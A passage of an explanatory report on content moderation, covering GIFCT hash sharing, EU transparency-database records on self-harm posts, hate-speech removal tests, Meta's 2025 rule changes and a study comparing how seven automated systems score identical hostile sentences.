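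The second objection is that sharing hashes can spread mistakes. Ofcom warned that if one platform wrongly classifies a video as terrorist propaganda and shares its hash, every company that relies on the database may repeat the error. GIFCT replies that a new hash never triggers automatic action on another member's platform, that each member makes its own decision, and that members can dispute or remove entries.

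That reply is only partly convincing. GIFCT doesn't dictate how members use the hashes, so it doesn't guarantee that a person looks at each match. At the end of 2025, members had left feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, the same share as a year earlier. Nearly all of that feedback agreed with the entry, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so the result may not hold for the other 98%. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a similar list for child sexual abuse images, has its assessors view every image its analysts find and runs separate quality checks, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. Terrorist content is harder to judge, because the same clip can be propaganda in one post and evidence in another.

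Errors and omissions may also fall unevenly. GIFCT acknowledges that counterterrorism in general is biased toward a focus on Islamist extremism, and says it is widening its criteria partly to address this.

### Hashes and AI systems

Hashing worked as well as it did after Christchurch because people kept posting the same footage. Facebook removed or blocked about 1.5 million copies in a day and found just over 800 distinct versions, which is very roughly 1,900 copies per version. An AI system writes a new answer or draws a new picture each time, so there is usually no earlier copy to match.

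An AI developer can still use hashes on what people upload. If someone gives a chatbot a known propaganda image and asks for a translated version, the developer can recognize the image before the model answers, much as Anthropic already does with known images of child sexual abuse. Text hashes, which GIFCT uses for manifestos, could also catch a harmful prompt that many people copy from the same forum, but they would probably miss the same request in different words. Once a generated image is circulating on social media, platforms can hash it like any other.

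Hashes can't help with the first request or the first output. For those a developer needs classifiers, which have the weakness Facebook described in 2019: they are least reliable on rare kinds of harm with few examples to learn from. Two AI developers with the same rule may therefore refuse different requests, and they have no list of matches to share that would bring them closer together. A GIFCT working group, whose report GIFCT (2025) published in December, found that detection of terrorist misuse was inconsistent across platforms, regions and languages and that small AI startups were especially vulnerable. (GIFCT plans to have members share indicators of threats as well as hashes.)

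AI-generated content could also weaken hashing on social media. The working group warned that extremists can use AI to mass-produce altered text, images and video to get past moderation. The people who edited the Christchurch video had to make each new version themselves. If software can make a different enough version for every upload, a platform will have to find each one separately, because the hash of one version will match few of the others.

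## Self-harm posts in European enforcement records

Companies supplied most of the figures on the Christchurch and Buffalo videos, and each company decided what to count. Since September 2023, the largest platforms in the European Union have had to report every moderation decision to a public database, using the same form. In principle, anyone can compare how often and how quickly the platforms act on the same kind of content. The records on suicide and self-harm differ greatly between platforms, but part of the difference comes from how the companies fill in the form.

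### What platforms must report

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies that host users' content to give a user a *statement of reasons* explaining why they removed or restricted something. Platforms must also send an anonymized version to the DSA Transparency Database, run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU had to start first. The rest followed in February 2024, except micro and small enterprises, according to *Commission launches Transparency Database*.

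In each statement, the company selects a type of content, such as text or video, and a category, such as violence or self-harm. It says what it did and whether it considers the content illegal or only incompatible with its own terms. It gives the dates of the post and the decision, and says whether software detected the content or made the decision.

The database does not include the posts or links to them. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025) describes the entries as basically category counts, of little use for judging the quality of moderation. Companies don't have to report how many people saw a post, and they submit nothing about posts they missed or decided to keep, so the database can't supply the shares in the first section's formula.

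### Twelve million decisions

In *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?*, the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, analyzed 12,194,588 statements that six platforms submitted between September 2023 and April 2024. It counted a statement if the company had selected self-harm as the main violation. That category also covers suicide, eating disorders and other self-injury.

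The rate per 1,000 users in the table below is a rough calculation from the EU user numbers that Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) collected for *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*. The last column comes from a sample of statements that the platforms uploaded from 15 to 21 April 2024.

| Platform | Self-harm decisions | Share of all six | Per 1,000 EU users | Decisions on same-day posts |
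|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 9,004,437 | 73.8% | 60 | 19% |
| TikTok | 2,892,658 | 23.7% | 19 | 94.4% |
| Facebook | 157,891 | 1.3% | 0.6 | 67% |
| Instagram | 117,615 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 87% |
| X | 16,705 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 100% (few cases) |
| Snapchat | 5,282 | 0.04% | 0.05 | 97% (few cases) |

The Foundation credits Pinterest and TikTok for the scale of their moderation and concludes that Meta's two platforms do far too little. The number of users can't explain the difference, since Facebook and Instagram each had more EU users than Pinterest or TikTok, but the amount of harmful content on each platform might. The Foundation responds to this possibility by citing its earlier research on Instagram, which found that one in eight posts under well-known suicide and self-harm hashtags actively promoted such behavior. That is good evidence that Instagram missed posts, but a search of those hashtags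 can't show how common such posts are on Instagram as a whole.

Of TikTok's decisions on self-harm posts, 94.4% concerned posts made the same day. This figure leaves out posts TikTok never found, so it doesn't show what share of all self-harm posts TikTok found within a day. Removing more old posts also lowers the same-day share. Suppose two platforms each delete 900 new posts on the day they appear, and one also deletes 900 posts from earlier years. That platform's same-day share is 50% rather than 100%, although it removed twice as many posts as the other.

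Something like this may have happened at Pinterest, where 23% of the decisions concerned content at least a year old. When Pinterest finds an image that breaks its rules, its software searches the site for other examples, so one discovery can lead to many older ones. Pinterest reported that in late 2023 it acted on 75% of violating self-harm content before anyone had viewed it. Facebook's older cases are harder to excuse on the available evidence. One in six of its decisions concerned content more than 100 days old, and its software found far less than Pinterest's did.

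About 85% of TikTok's self-harm decisions over the eight months concerned text and only 10% video. The Foundation did not calculate speed separately for text and video, so TikTok may have been slower with videos than it was overall.

Some of the Foundation's statements don't match its tables. It says X acted on 0.002% as much content as Pinterest, but the eight-month totals give about 0.19%. It also says all of X's decisions led to an account being suspended or terminated, but its table lists only seven account suspensions. The other 16,698 decisions restricted the content's visibility and partly suspended the service.

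A more important problem is that the Foundation's figure for Instagram videos may be too low. The Foundation criticizes Instagram because only 2% of its decisions concerned video, even though its short videos carry the highest risk. But Instagram labeled 79% of its decisions "synthetic media", a category that can include video. The Foundation suspected that this label was a reporting error, which would also make the 2% figure unreliable.

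### Where Meta's own figures disagree

Meta also publishes voluntary reports on its enforcement worldwide. For the first quarter of 2024, it reported acting on 5.8 million pieces of suicide and self-harm content on Instagram. The Molly Rose Foundation calculated that Instagram should have submitted about 464,000 statements if EU users accounted for a proportional share of that content. It submitted 39,868. Facebook submitted 54,148, or 7.6% of the expected number.

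Meta may have made mistakes, or it may count different things as actions in the two sets of figures. For example, Instagram's statements mention only removed content and terminated accounts, but the Foundation had seen the app cover posts with sensitivity screens. Those screens could explain some of the gap if Meta counts them in only one set of figures.

If the voluntary figures are right and the same gap existed throughout the eight months, Facebook's rate would rise to about 8 decisions per 1,000 users and Instagram's to about 5, both still below the 19 that TikTok reported.

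### Why X reported only illegal content

The comparison with X is much weaker. Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million statements from the database's first two months, in autumn 2023. Across eight platforms, companies classified 99.8% of the content as incompatible with their own terms and 0.2% as illegal. X submitted only about 270,000 statements but classified 100% of its cases as illegal, so its statements must make up most of the 0.2%.

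X's users are very unlikely to have posted content so different from everyone else's. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) report in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that X has submitted statements only on illegal content since the database began. Its 16,705 self-harm decisions therefore probably exclude whatever it removed under its own rules. The same practice distorts Drolsbach and Pröllochs's finding that TikTok made more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X.

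Other companies' records have large gaps too. The DSA requires platforms to publish periodic transparency reports with totals, and Trujillo and colleagues compared those totals with the database for the second half of 2025. The table covers decisions about all kinds of content that companies made on their own initiative, under their own terms of service.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the company's report |
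|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The two sources agree to within about 10% for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. But the database lists fewer than one million such decisions by Snapchat, which reported almost 20 million elsewhere. A similar gap in 2023 and 2024 would explain much of Snapchat's tiny share of the self-harm decisions. Trujillo and colleagues say they can't tell which source is more accurate, because the companies may count or interpret the categories differently in each.

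### Whether reporting has improved

Platforms' reporting barely improved in the database's first year. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) compared the database's first 100 days with the 100 days up to 31 October 2024. Platforms have to choose a reason for each decision, and one option, "scope of platform service", covers anything from age limits to nudity. The average share of statements that used it fell only from 42.7% to 41.0%. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

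X continued to report that people made almost all its moderation decisions and always acted on the day of the post. Tessa and colleagues consider this implausible because X says it mainly moderates synthetic media, which is hard to detect by hand at scale. For this reason, and because the sample is small, X's perfect same-day score for self-harm deserves little weight.

Other errors were more basic. On a single day in May 2024, TikTok submitted about 12,000 statements recording that it had moderated content before the user published it. Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers", a status that EU countries give to expert organizations, before the status officially existed. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) suggests that Snapchat confused it with its own program of the same name.

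The database can be useful when companies complete it carefully. In September 2024, Tessa and colleagues noticed a sudden rise in LinkedIn's decisions. LinkedIn had labeled these decisions specifically as harm to civic discourse or elections, so the researchers could tell that it was removing comments with election misinformation posted about 45 days earlier. They could not explain most of the other peaks they examined.

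Since July 2025, new EU rules have required companies to use the same templates for their transparency reports, and the Commission has adjusted the database to match. Researchers can therefore compare the two by computer, which is how Trujillo and colleagues found the discrepancies above. X's transparency report was fairly complete and consistent, unlike its database entries. Despite the better format, all eight platforms still had problems with the information they reported.

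The measures that would be most useful for comparing companies have some problems. For example, the templates ask for the recall of moderation software, meaning the share of violations it catches. Facebook reported 52%, while YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads. It seems much more likely that the companies calculated recall differently than that Facebook's software catches a share of violations more than 300 times as large as YouTube's does for users' content.

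Timing is another weakness. The law requires companies to submit statements "without undue delay", but in late 2025 the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. A sample of statements submitted in one week, like the Molly Rose Foundation's, may therefore contain decisions from several weeks.

### Reporting posts and counting removals

Outsiders can report posts and see what happens instead of relying on companies' records. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed an EU code of conduct, promising to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove illegal content (*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, 2025). More companies joined later. To test them, the European Commission asks organizations with expertise in hate speech to report posts for up to six weeks and record the results.

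This design reduces the effect of two factors that complicate the self-harm figures. The organizations have already found the posts, so a company's ability to detect them matters less. Companies are also supposed to judge the posts against European and national criminal law, so differences between their own rules matter less too. Much of the remaining difference between companies comes from how each one interprets the law and whether it acts.

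The latest round ran in November and December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) summarizes the official results, which cover 3,356 reports by 41 organizations from 24 countries. Companies removed 60.6% of the reported content. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated the round, published removal rates by company for more than 2,000 cases from its own participants. Some of these organizations reported posts as ordinary users and others through special channels for trusted partners.

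The table compares the results in INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) with the 2021 results in the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2021).

| Company | Removed, 2021 (Commission) | Removed, 2025, ordinary reports (INACH) | Removed, 2025, partner reports (INACH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 80.1% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Facebook | 70.2% | 60.4% | 35.5% |
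| Instagram | 66.2% | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| YouTube | 58.8% | 26.9% | No data |
| X (Twitter in 2021) | 49.8% | 53% | 52.6% |

TikTok had the highest rate of the five each time, but the columns do not show a trend because the Commission changed its method after the seventh round, in 2022. Companies removed 63.6% of the reported content in that round, according to the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022). The Commission warns in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that the 2025 results are not comparable with earlier ones.

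Removal rates for the same round differ depending on who counts the cases. TikTok's official rates are 67.7% for ordinary reports and 83.8% for designated channels, both higher than INACH's. The official figures list only 241 of 362 reports as valid cases. Every company in the test except X considered a significant share of its cases disputed or mistaken, often because an organization had used the wrong reporting channel. A post that stays up may also be legal, in which case the company was right to keep it.

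The reporting channel also matters, though not in a consistent direction. INACH found that Facebook removed fewer of the posts reported by trusted partners than of those reported by ordinary users. But digiQ, whose data INACH had not yet included, found in its own 2025 monitoring that companies removed over 85% of the illegal content it reported through expert channels. When digiQ reported posts through ordinary channels, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess them. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up, according to *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* (INACH).

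The companies also judge different posts, whereas researchers can give automated systems identical sentences to judge. Each organization reports what it finds on each platform, in its own language. In Malta, companies removed none of the reported text or video in Maltese, even when the organization supplied translations. A company that happened to receive more reports in Maltese would therefore look worse. Removal is also not always a clear result, because X and YouTube sometimes blocked a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere.

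Companies might also behave differently during a test. EUbusiness reported that an EU-funded project used a very similar method outside the fifth official round and found lower removal rates at some companies. Those companies may have been more careful during the official round, but the project may also have reported harder cases.

Using this design for self-harm would require agreeing on a standard first. Organizations that report hate speech can refer to criminal law, but most self-harm content that platforms remove is apparently legal. In the Molly Rose Foundation's analysis, platforms other than X classified only 12 of more than 12 million items as illegal. Without an agreed standard, testers would have to judge each post by the company's own rules, and a company with narrow rules could score well while leaving up posts that another would remove.

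## Different incentives and Meta's rule changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta loosened some of its rules and cut back automated enforcement of others. Its software had not become worse, so this is a good case for studying how much a company's incentives determine what it removes.

### What Meta changed and why

Meta replaced its US fact-checkers with Community Notes. Users write notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if people on both political sides agree with it (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Meta also relaxed its hateful-conduct rules on topics such as gender and sexual identity (The Star, 2026, *Watchdog*) and began recommending political content again.

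Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the changes to automated enforcement. Software would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, but Meta would rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. In the US, it switched off systems that made too many mistakes and began requiring more confidence before removing content. Meta lowered all three factors in the formula from the first section: the share its rules covered, the share it found and the share of finds it acted on.

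Meta's stated reasons were free expression and accuracy. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, argued that governments and traditional media had "pushed to censor more and more". Meta also estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. Some free-speech advocates had wanted such changes for years. FIRE, an American free-speech group, noted that the changes closely followed its 2024 recommendations. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that its automated systems made mistakes and pointed out that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

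Many people saw the changes instead as an attempt to appease Donald Trump, who took office 13 days later. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* noted that Joel Kaplan, a Republican operative who had become Meta's head of public policy the week before, presented the changes on "Fox and Friends". Zuckerberg also attributed the changes partly to political pressure, but he said the pressure had produced the old rules.

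Cost is a third possible reason for the changes. Facebook planned to spend $3.7 billion, or 5% of its revenue, on moderation in 2019, according to *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022). In December 2025 Meta said that better AI would let it use less human review. But that saving depends on newer software, so it is weak evidence about why Meta changed its rules in January 2025.

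### What Meta's figures show

Meta measures the *prevalence* of violating content, which is the estimated share of all views that are of such content. Meta has reported little change in prevalence since January 2025 for most kinds of violation. The main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook. The later rows below draw on Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

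| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
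| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in 18 months, but the later numbers are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the labeling changed. The best evidence that the policy had a harmful effect comes from the second quarter of 2025, because Meta itself attributed that quarter's increase to its changes.

Meta also reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US by the end of March 2025, and later that it had cut them by more than 75%. SMEX, another digital-rights group, objected that a company that looks for fewer violations will make fewer mistakes. Meta's figures partly support this. The share of its removals that were wrong was 10–20% in December 2024 and about 8–9% worldwide in mid-2026. If Meta had removed as much as before, even a fall from 20% to 8% would have reduced the number of mistakes by only 60%. The rest of the US reduction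 probably came from removing less, although the global and US figures may not be fully comparable.

### What independent studies found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party. It compared the six months before the changes with the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

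The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Dividing CCDH's counts by those totals shows a smaller change.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 1,000 comments, before | Per 1,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
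| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 10.9 | 13.9 |

Threats and hateful comments became around 70% more common as a share of all comments, while the share of harassment stayed the same. In total, the politicians received far more of all three. Much of that increase may come from Meta's decision to recommend political posts again, which brought more people to these pages, rather than from weaker enforcement. CCDH used AI models to sort the comments and reported about 79% accuracy, so the individual counts are rough.

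The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar pattern on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) reports that antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30 after 4 February 2025, while total comments increased eightfold. ADL concluded from the fairly steady proportion of antisemitic comments that Meta was reducing all moderation. But wider distribution of political posts better explains the rise in ordinary comments, since Meta had no reason to remove most of those before.

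Meta replied to CCDH that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. This and CCDH's finding could both be true, because Meta's figure covers views across its platform, while CCDH and ADL looked only at comments to politicians, who attract unusual amounts of abuse. Meta also counts violations under its looser rules, so its figure could stay level even if users saw more of what the old rules prohibited.

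There is less evidence on the end of fact-checking. By September 2026, more than 1.4 million Community Notes contributors had produced over 50,000 notes, and Meta said that more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July. Mündges objects that these numbers are weak evidence of whether the notes work. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed notes from the 2026 midterm elections and found that they reached politicians' posts, but that volunteers behave differently from professional fact-checkers.

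### Why profit can lead to different rules

Two companies that care only about profit can choose different rules for the same content. When a platform removes a post, it may lose the person who wrote it and the people who wanted to read it, but it may also keep users and advertisers whom the post would have driven away. An ad-funded platform compares the advertising revenue it would lose with the advertising revenue it would keep. A subscription platform compares subscription fees, so it may prefer a small audience that pays well. A regulator can change either calculation by fining companies that leave certain posts up.

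Liu and colleagues turn part of this into a mathematical model. They place people evenly on a scale from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme) according to what they post. Everyone agrees on how extreme a post is, and each person dislikes only posts more extreme than their own. The platform picks a threshold, *y*, and removes everything above it. If everyone between *x* and *y* joins, a person at position *x* gets

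benefit = α*x* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²)/2.

The first term is the enjoyment of posting, which is greater for more extreme people. The second, *v*, is the enjoyment of reading, and the last term is the discomfort caused by more extreme posts. People join if the benefit is at least zero, or at least the fee if there is one.

The ad-funded platform earns a fixed amount per user, so it wants as many users as possible. The mildest person, at *x* = 0, joins only if *y* is no higher than √(2*v*). If the platform moderates, it sets the threshold at that value, because a stricter one would lose extreme users without gaining anyone. A subscription platform must also leave the mildest person enough benefit to cover the fee, so it has to remove more. Its most profitable fee is 2*v*/3, which puts the threshold at √(2*v*/3).

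Either platform may also do better by removing nothing. The table applies the formulas to an invented case with *v* = 0.24.

| Extra enjoyment extreme people get from posting (α) | Ad-funded platform | Subscription platform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Removes posts above 0.69 | Removes posts above 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Removes posts above 0.69 | Removes nothing |

When α is 0.2, an unmoderated ad-funded platform would attract only the most extreme 45% of people, while moderating at the threshold of 0.69 attracts the mildest 69%. When α is 0.5, extreme people value posting so much that the subscription platform earns more by charging them a high fee and leaving everything up. The main result is that ad-funded platforms are more likely to moderate, but subscription platforms are stricter when they do.

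Liu and colleagues also looked at 103 real platforms. Only two did not moderate content, and both were funded mainly by subscriptions. Ad-funded platforms tended to have less restrictive policies. These findings fit the model, but a comparison of written policies can't show that the difference was caused by how the platforms were funded.

In the main version of this model, advertisers pay the same for each user regardless of what the platform hosts. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, instead assume that advertisers suffer reputational harm when a platform hosts "unsafe" but not clearly illegal content. Users may like or dislike that content, and they always dislike ads. The platform chooses its ad price and how much to moderate.

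Stricter moderation then makes the platform safer for brands, but it can also drive away users who enjoy the unsafe content. In the simplest version, the platform removes nothing if

λ ≤ φ*r*,

where λ is an advertiser's loss from unsafe content, φ is how much users like that content and *r* is what an advertiser earns per user. If φ is 0.1 and *r* is 0.9, for example, a platform whose advertisers lose 0.05 will not moderate, while one whose advertisers lose 0.3 will remove some of the content. So two ad-funded platforms with identical users can choose different rules because one sells to more cautious brands. Madio and Quinn also find that fiercer competition for users tends to loosen moderation.

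The models disagree about why an ad-funded platform moderates. For Liu and colleagues it does so to attract users, and for Madio and Quinn to keep advertisers, even at the cost of some users. Both reasons are plausible, and evidence cited by Madio and Quinn suggests that outside pressure has real effects. YouTube tightened its rules after major advertisers left, and creators then shifted effort to Patreon, which relies on subscriptions. In Germany, a law requiring platforms to remove illegal content quickly reduced the amount and intensity of hate speech in tweets on sensitive topics. (Advertisers' joint standards later became the subject of a lawsuit.)

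Neither model explains Meta's January 2025 rule changes well. Meta earned its money from ads before and after the changes, and Liu and colleagues deliberately leave out partisan content, which was central to the dispute. Neither model includes a government that might punish a company for removing too much. Advertisers may even have preferred the old rules. ADL warned that the new ones could hurt Meta's ad revenue, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*.

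### Incentive, conviction or inability

Inability is the easiest explanation to test, because a company can only choose to stop finding content that it is able to find. Meta switched off working detection systems, and it continued to hide bullying from teenagers proactively while relying more on user reports for adults. CCDH's figures, which Ynetnews repeats, show automated removals falling from 35 million to 17.2 million in six months. Meta could therefore find much of this content, though perhaps not with as few mistakes as it wanted.

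That defense becomes weaker as the software improves. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find more nudity on Facebook, and the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. If mistakes were the reason for cutting back, Meta should resume automated removal of hateful posts once its software can judge them accurately. Three Democratic senators have already asked why it hasn't. Their *Letter to Meta* (Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich, 2025) cites Meta's claim that AI now detects violations more accurately than users' reports do. It also describes blatantly antisemitic posts that Meta reviewed twice and decided to keep, so a failure to find them can't be the explanation.

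In Liu and colleagues' model, an ad-funded platform can lose users when its moderation technology improves. Such a company might choose not to invest in better detection and later truthfully say that it can't find the content. To rule this out, outsiders would need to know what the company had tried to build as well as what its current software can do.

Conviction is harder to separate from incentives, since a company can believe in a policy that also benefits it. A conviction should hold even when it works against the company's interests, and it should not depend on who is in power. Meta's record on this test is mixed. Zuckerberg defended free expression in a speech at Georgetown in 2019, long before Trump's second term, but that year he also argued that rules against harassment protect speech by keeping people from being frightened into silence. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression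 at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised the new policy from a libertarian position but, as the title indicates, wanted changes that go beyond politics.

Comparing countries is another way to test whether principle or incentives better explain Meta's changes. In June 2026 AFP was still checking facts for Meta in 26 languages, including in the European Union, so Meta was treating the same false post differently depending on the country. If Meta thought professional fact-checking was wrong in principle, it would have reason to end it everywhere. Differences in legal and political pressure could explain why it kept fact-checkers in some countries, but so could a gradual rollout, and in September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The European Union would be more informative to watch, because regulators there can penalize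 Meta for doing too little. If Meta keeps fact-checkers only where governments want them, incentives will be the better explanation.

Given the timing, political pressure probably contributed to Meta's 2025 changes, but the timing doesn't show how much Meta would have changed without that pressure. A change of government in the US could provide better evidence. If Meta became stricter again under an administration that wanted more moderation, with no new evidence about mistakes or harm, it would be hard to attribute either change mainly to conviction.

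## The same sentences judged by seven automated systems

In January 2025 Meta changed its rules, its software and the posts it recommended at about the same time, so the effect of each change is hard to isolate. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, avoided this problem by writing their own sentences and giving the same ones to seven automated systems. Differences in the results therefore can't come from what users posted, who reported it or how a company counted its decisions. The systems still disagreed substantially about most of the groups in the test.

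### How the test worked

The researchers assembled more than 1.3 million English sentences from interchangeable parts. Each hostile sentence began with "All" or "Some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most continued with one of 70 endings, ranging from "and we can't let them continue unchecked" to calls for extermination or arson. The researchers used the same 7,668 hostile sentences for every group. About 379,000 more sentences were positive or neutral.

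The groups covered race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, but also education, class, ideology and interests such as animal rights. Some of the terms were neutral and others were slurs.

Two of the seven systems were moderation endpoints, services that score whatever text a customer sends, one from OpenAI and one from the French developer Mistral. A third, Perspective API, is a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is. The other four were general chat models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Fasching and Lelkes prompted these to act as moderators by rating each sentence from 1 to 10 for hate speech and deciding whether to flag it. They left hate speech undefined to see how each model understood the term.

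All the scores run from 0 to 1, but they are less comparable than the shared scale suggests. An endpoint's score is its confidence that a text breaks a rule, while a chat model's rating is a judgment of severity. Perspective measures toxicity, which includes ordinary rudeness. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean different things in different systems. It is safer to compare how one system treats two groups, or which sentences each system flags.

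Prompt wording probably doesn't explain the differences between the chat models. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences. Each model's answers were nearly the same with every prompt, and the answers still differed between models.

### Which groups divided the systems

The table gives average scores for the hostile sentences, first for all 125 groups and then for two of them.

| System | All groups | "Woke people" | Christians |
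|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 0.80 | 0.74 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.58–0.71 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.58–0.71 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

OpenAI's endpoint had the lowest score of all for attacks on "woke people" but one of the highest for the same attacks on Christians, so it wasn't lenient across the board. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes OpenAI's published definition of hate. The quoted passage lists characteristics such as race, religion and disability but doesn't mention political views, so the low score for "woke people" may reflect OpenAI's rule rather than a mistake.

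Scores varied least for sexual orientation, gender and race, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 0.19 to 0.23. They varied more for class (0.30), education (0.31) and interest groups (0.31). This may be partly because rules against hate speech usually name race and sexual orientation, while each developer has to decide for itself whether an insult to college students counts. Average scores were also higher for race (0.79) than for education (0.56), which may explain some of the difference, since scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary.

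Some of the hostile sentences are not clearly hate speech. The 125 groups include Nazis and the phrases include "are evil", so "All Nazis are evil" counts as hateful in the test. A system that gives this sentence a low score has not necessarily failed to protect anyone.

Fasching and Lelkes also measured the spread of each system's scores, and they interpret a wide spread as inconsistency. The middle half of the scores spanned 0.75 at OpenAI's endpoint and only 0.01 at Mistral's. A wide spread can also be a sign that a system distinguishes between mild and severe sentences. "Some Boomers are too sensitive" should score lower than a call for extermination, but Mistral's endpoint scored nearly everything close to the maximum.

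Each system also has a cutoff and flags only sentences that score above it. Judging from the results, OpenAI's cutoff was about 0.40 and Mistral's about 0.63, so only OpenAI's endpoint would flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both. The chat models' cutoffs differed by group. Claude and GPT-4o, for example, flagged nearly every hostile sentence that contained certain slurs, even when they gave it a low score.

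### Praise that contains a slur

The systems' scores differed most clearly for sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people". When the slur targeted Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, while those of OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.02 to 0.14.

Each result follows from a reasonable rule. One platform might remove any sentence that contains a slur, even if the sentence praises the group, because the word itself can hurt the people it refers to and the praise may be sarcastic. Another platform might judge what the sentence says about the group and keep these sentences, because a ban on the word would also remove posts by people who quote it, discuss it or use it with pride. Fasching and Lelkes classify these sentences as implicit hate speech, which assumes the first rule is right.

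The hate speech rule for ShieldGemma, Google's open-weight moderation model, prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. It doesn't specify how to treat a sentence that contains a slur but refers to the group positively.

Chance and Chang tested this problem on 300 texts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), each containing one of three slurs. About half were tweets, and the rest came from existing research datasets. For that study, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory. It found that Perspective often rated reclaimed or quoted slurs as attacks when the annotators did not. Chance and Chang compared Perspective with eight newer systems, and none agreed reliably with the annotators. They scored between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard,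 a model designed to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

Chance and Chang then added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is allowed. It made fewer mistakes overall, but mainly because it gave lower scores to everything, including derogatory texts. The new wording made the model more lenient without making it much better at telling the two uses apart. (They also report changing the judgments of OpenAI's endpoint with a prompt. That result needs caution, because Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, found that the endpoint kept to its own categories when they gave it other rules.)

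### Which system makes fewer mistakes

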